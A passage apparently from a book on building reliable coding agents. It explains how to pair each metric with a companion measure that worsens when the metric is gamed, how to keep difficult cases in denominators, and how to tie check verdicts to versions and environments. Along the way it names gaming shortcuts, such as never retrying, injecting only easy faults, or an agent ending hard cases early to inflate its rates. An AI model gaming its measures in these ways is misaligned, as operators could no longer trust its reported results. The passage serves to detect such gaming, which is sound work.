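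The usual remedy is to pair each measure with one that gets worse when someone games it:

| Measure | Shortcut | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate writes | Never retry | Refunds that the shop owes but hasn't paid |
| Coverage | Read everything | Tool calls and cost per task |
| Context retained | Never trim | Runs that exceed the context window |
| Recovery | Inject only easy faults | Recovery for each type of fault |
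| Silent failures | Log a warning on every run | Share of alarms that are real |

A diagnostic also has to keep difficult cases in its denominators. If an agent can end a difficult case early and the operator then leaves that case out, every rate improves. In Im's trace format, the task determines which runs count towards a rate before the agent starts, and a step counts as executed only if the record points to evidence for it, such as a tool call.

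A check that never ran can also look like a check that passed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore ties each verdict to the version of the checking program, the version of the work it checked, and the environment in which the check ran. For the refund agent, the record should also show when the checking program last read the payment service's list. If it failed to read the list at midnight, the duplicate rate could be zero the next morning simply because the program hadn't checked for duplicates.
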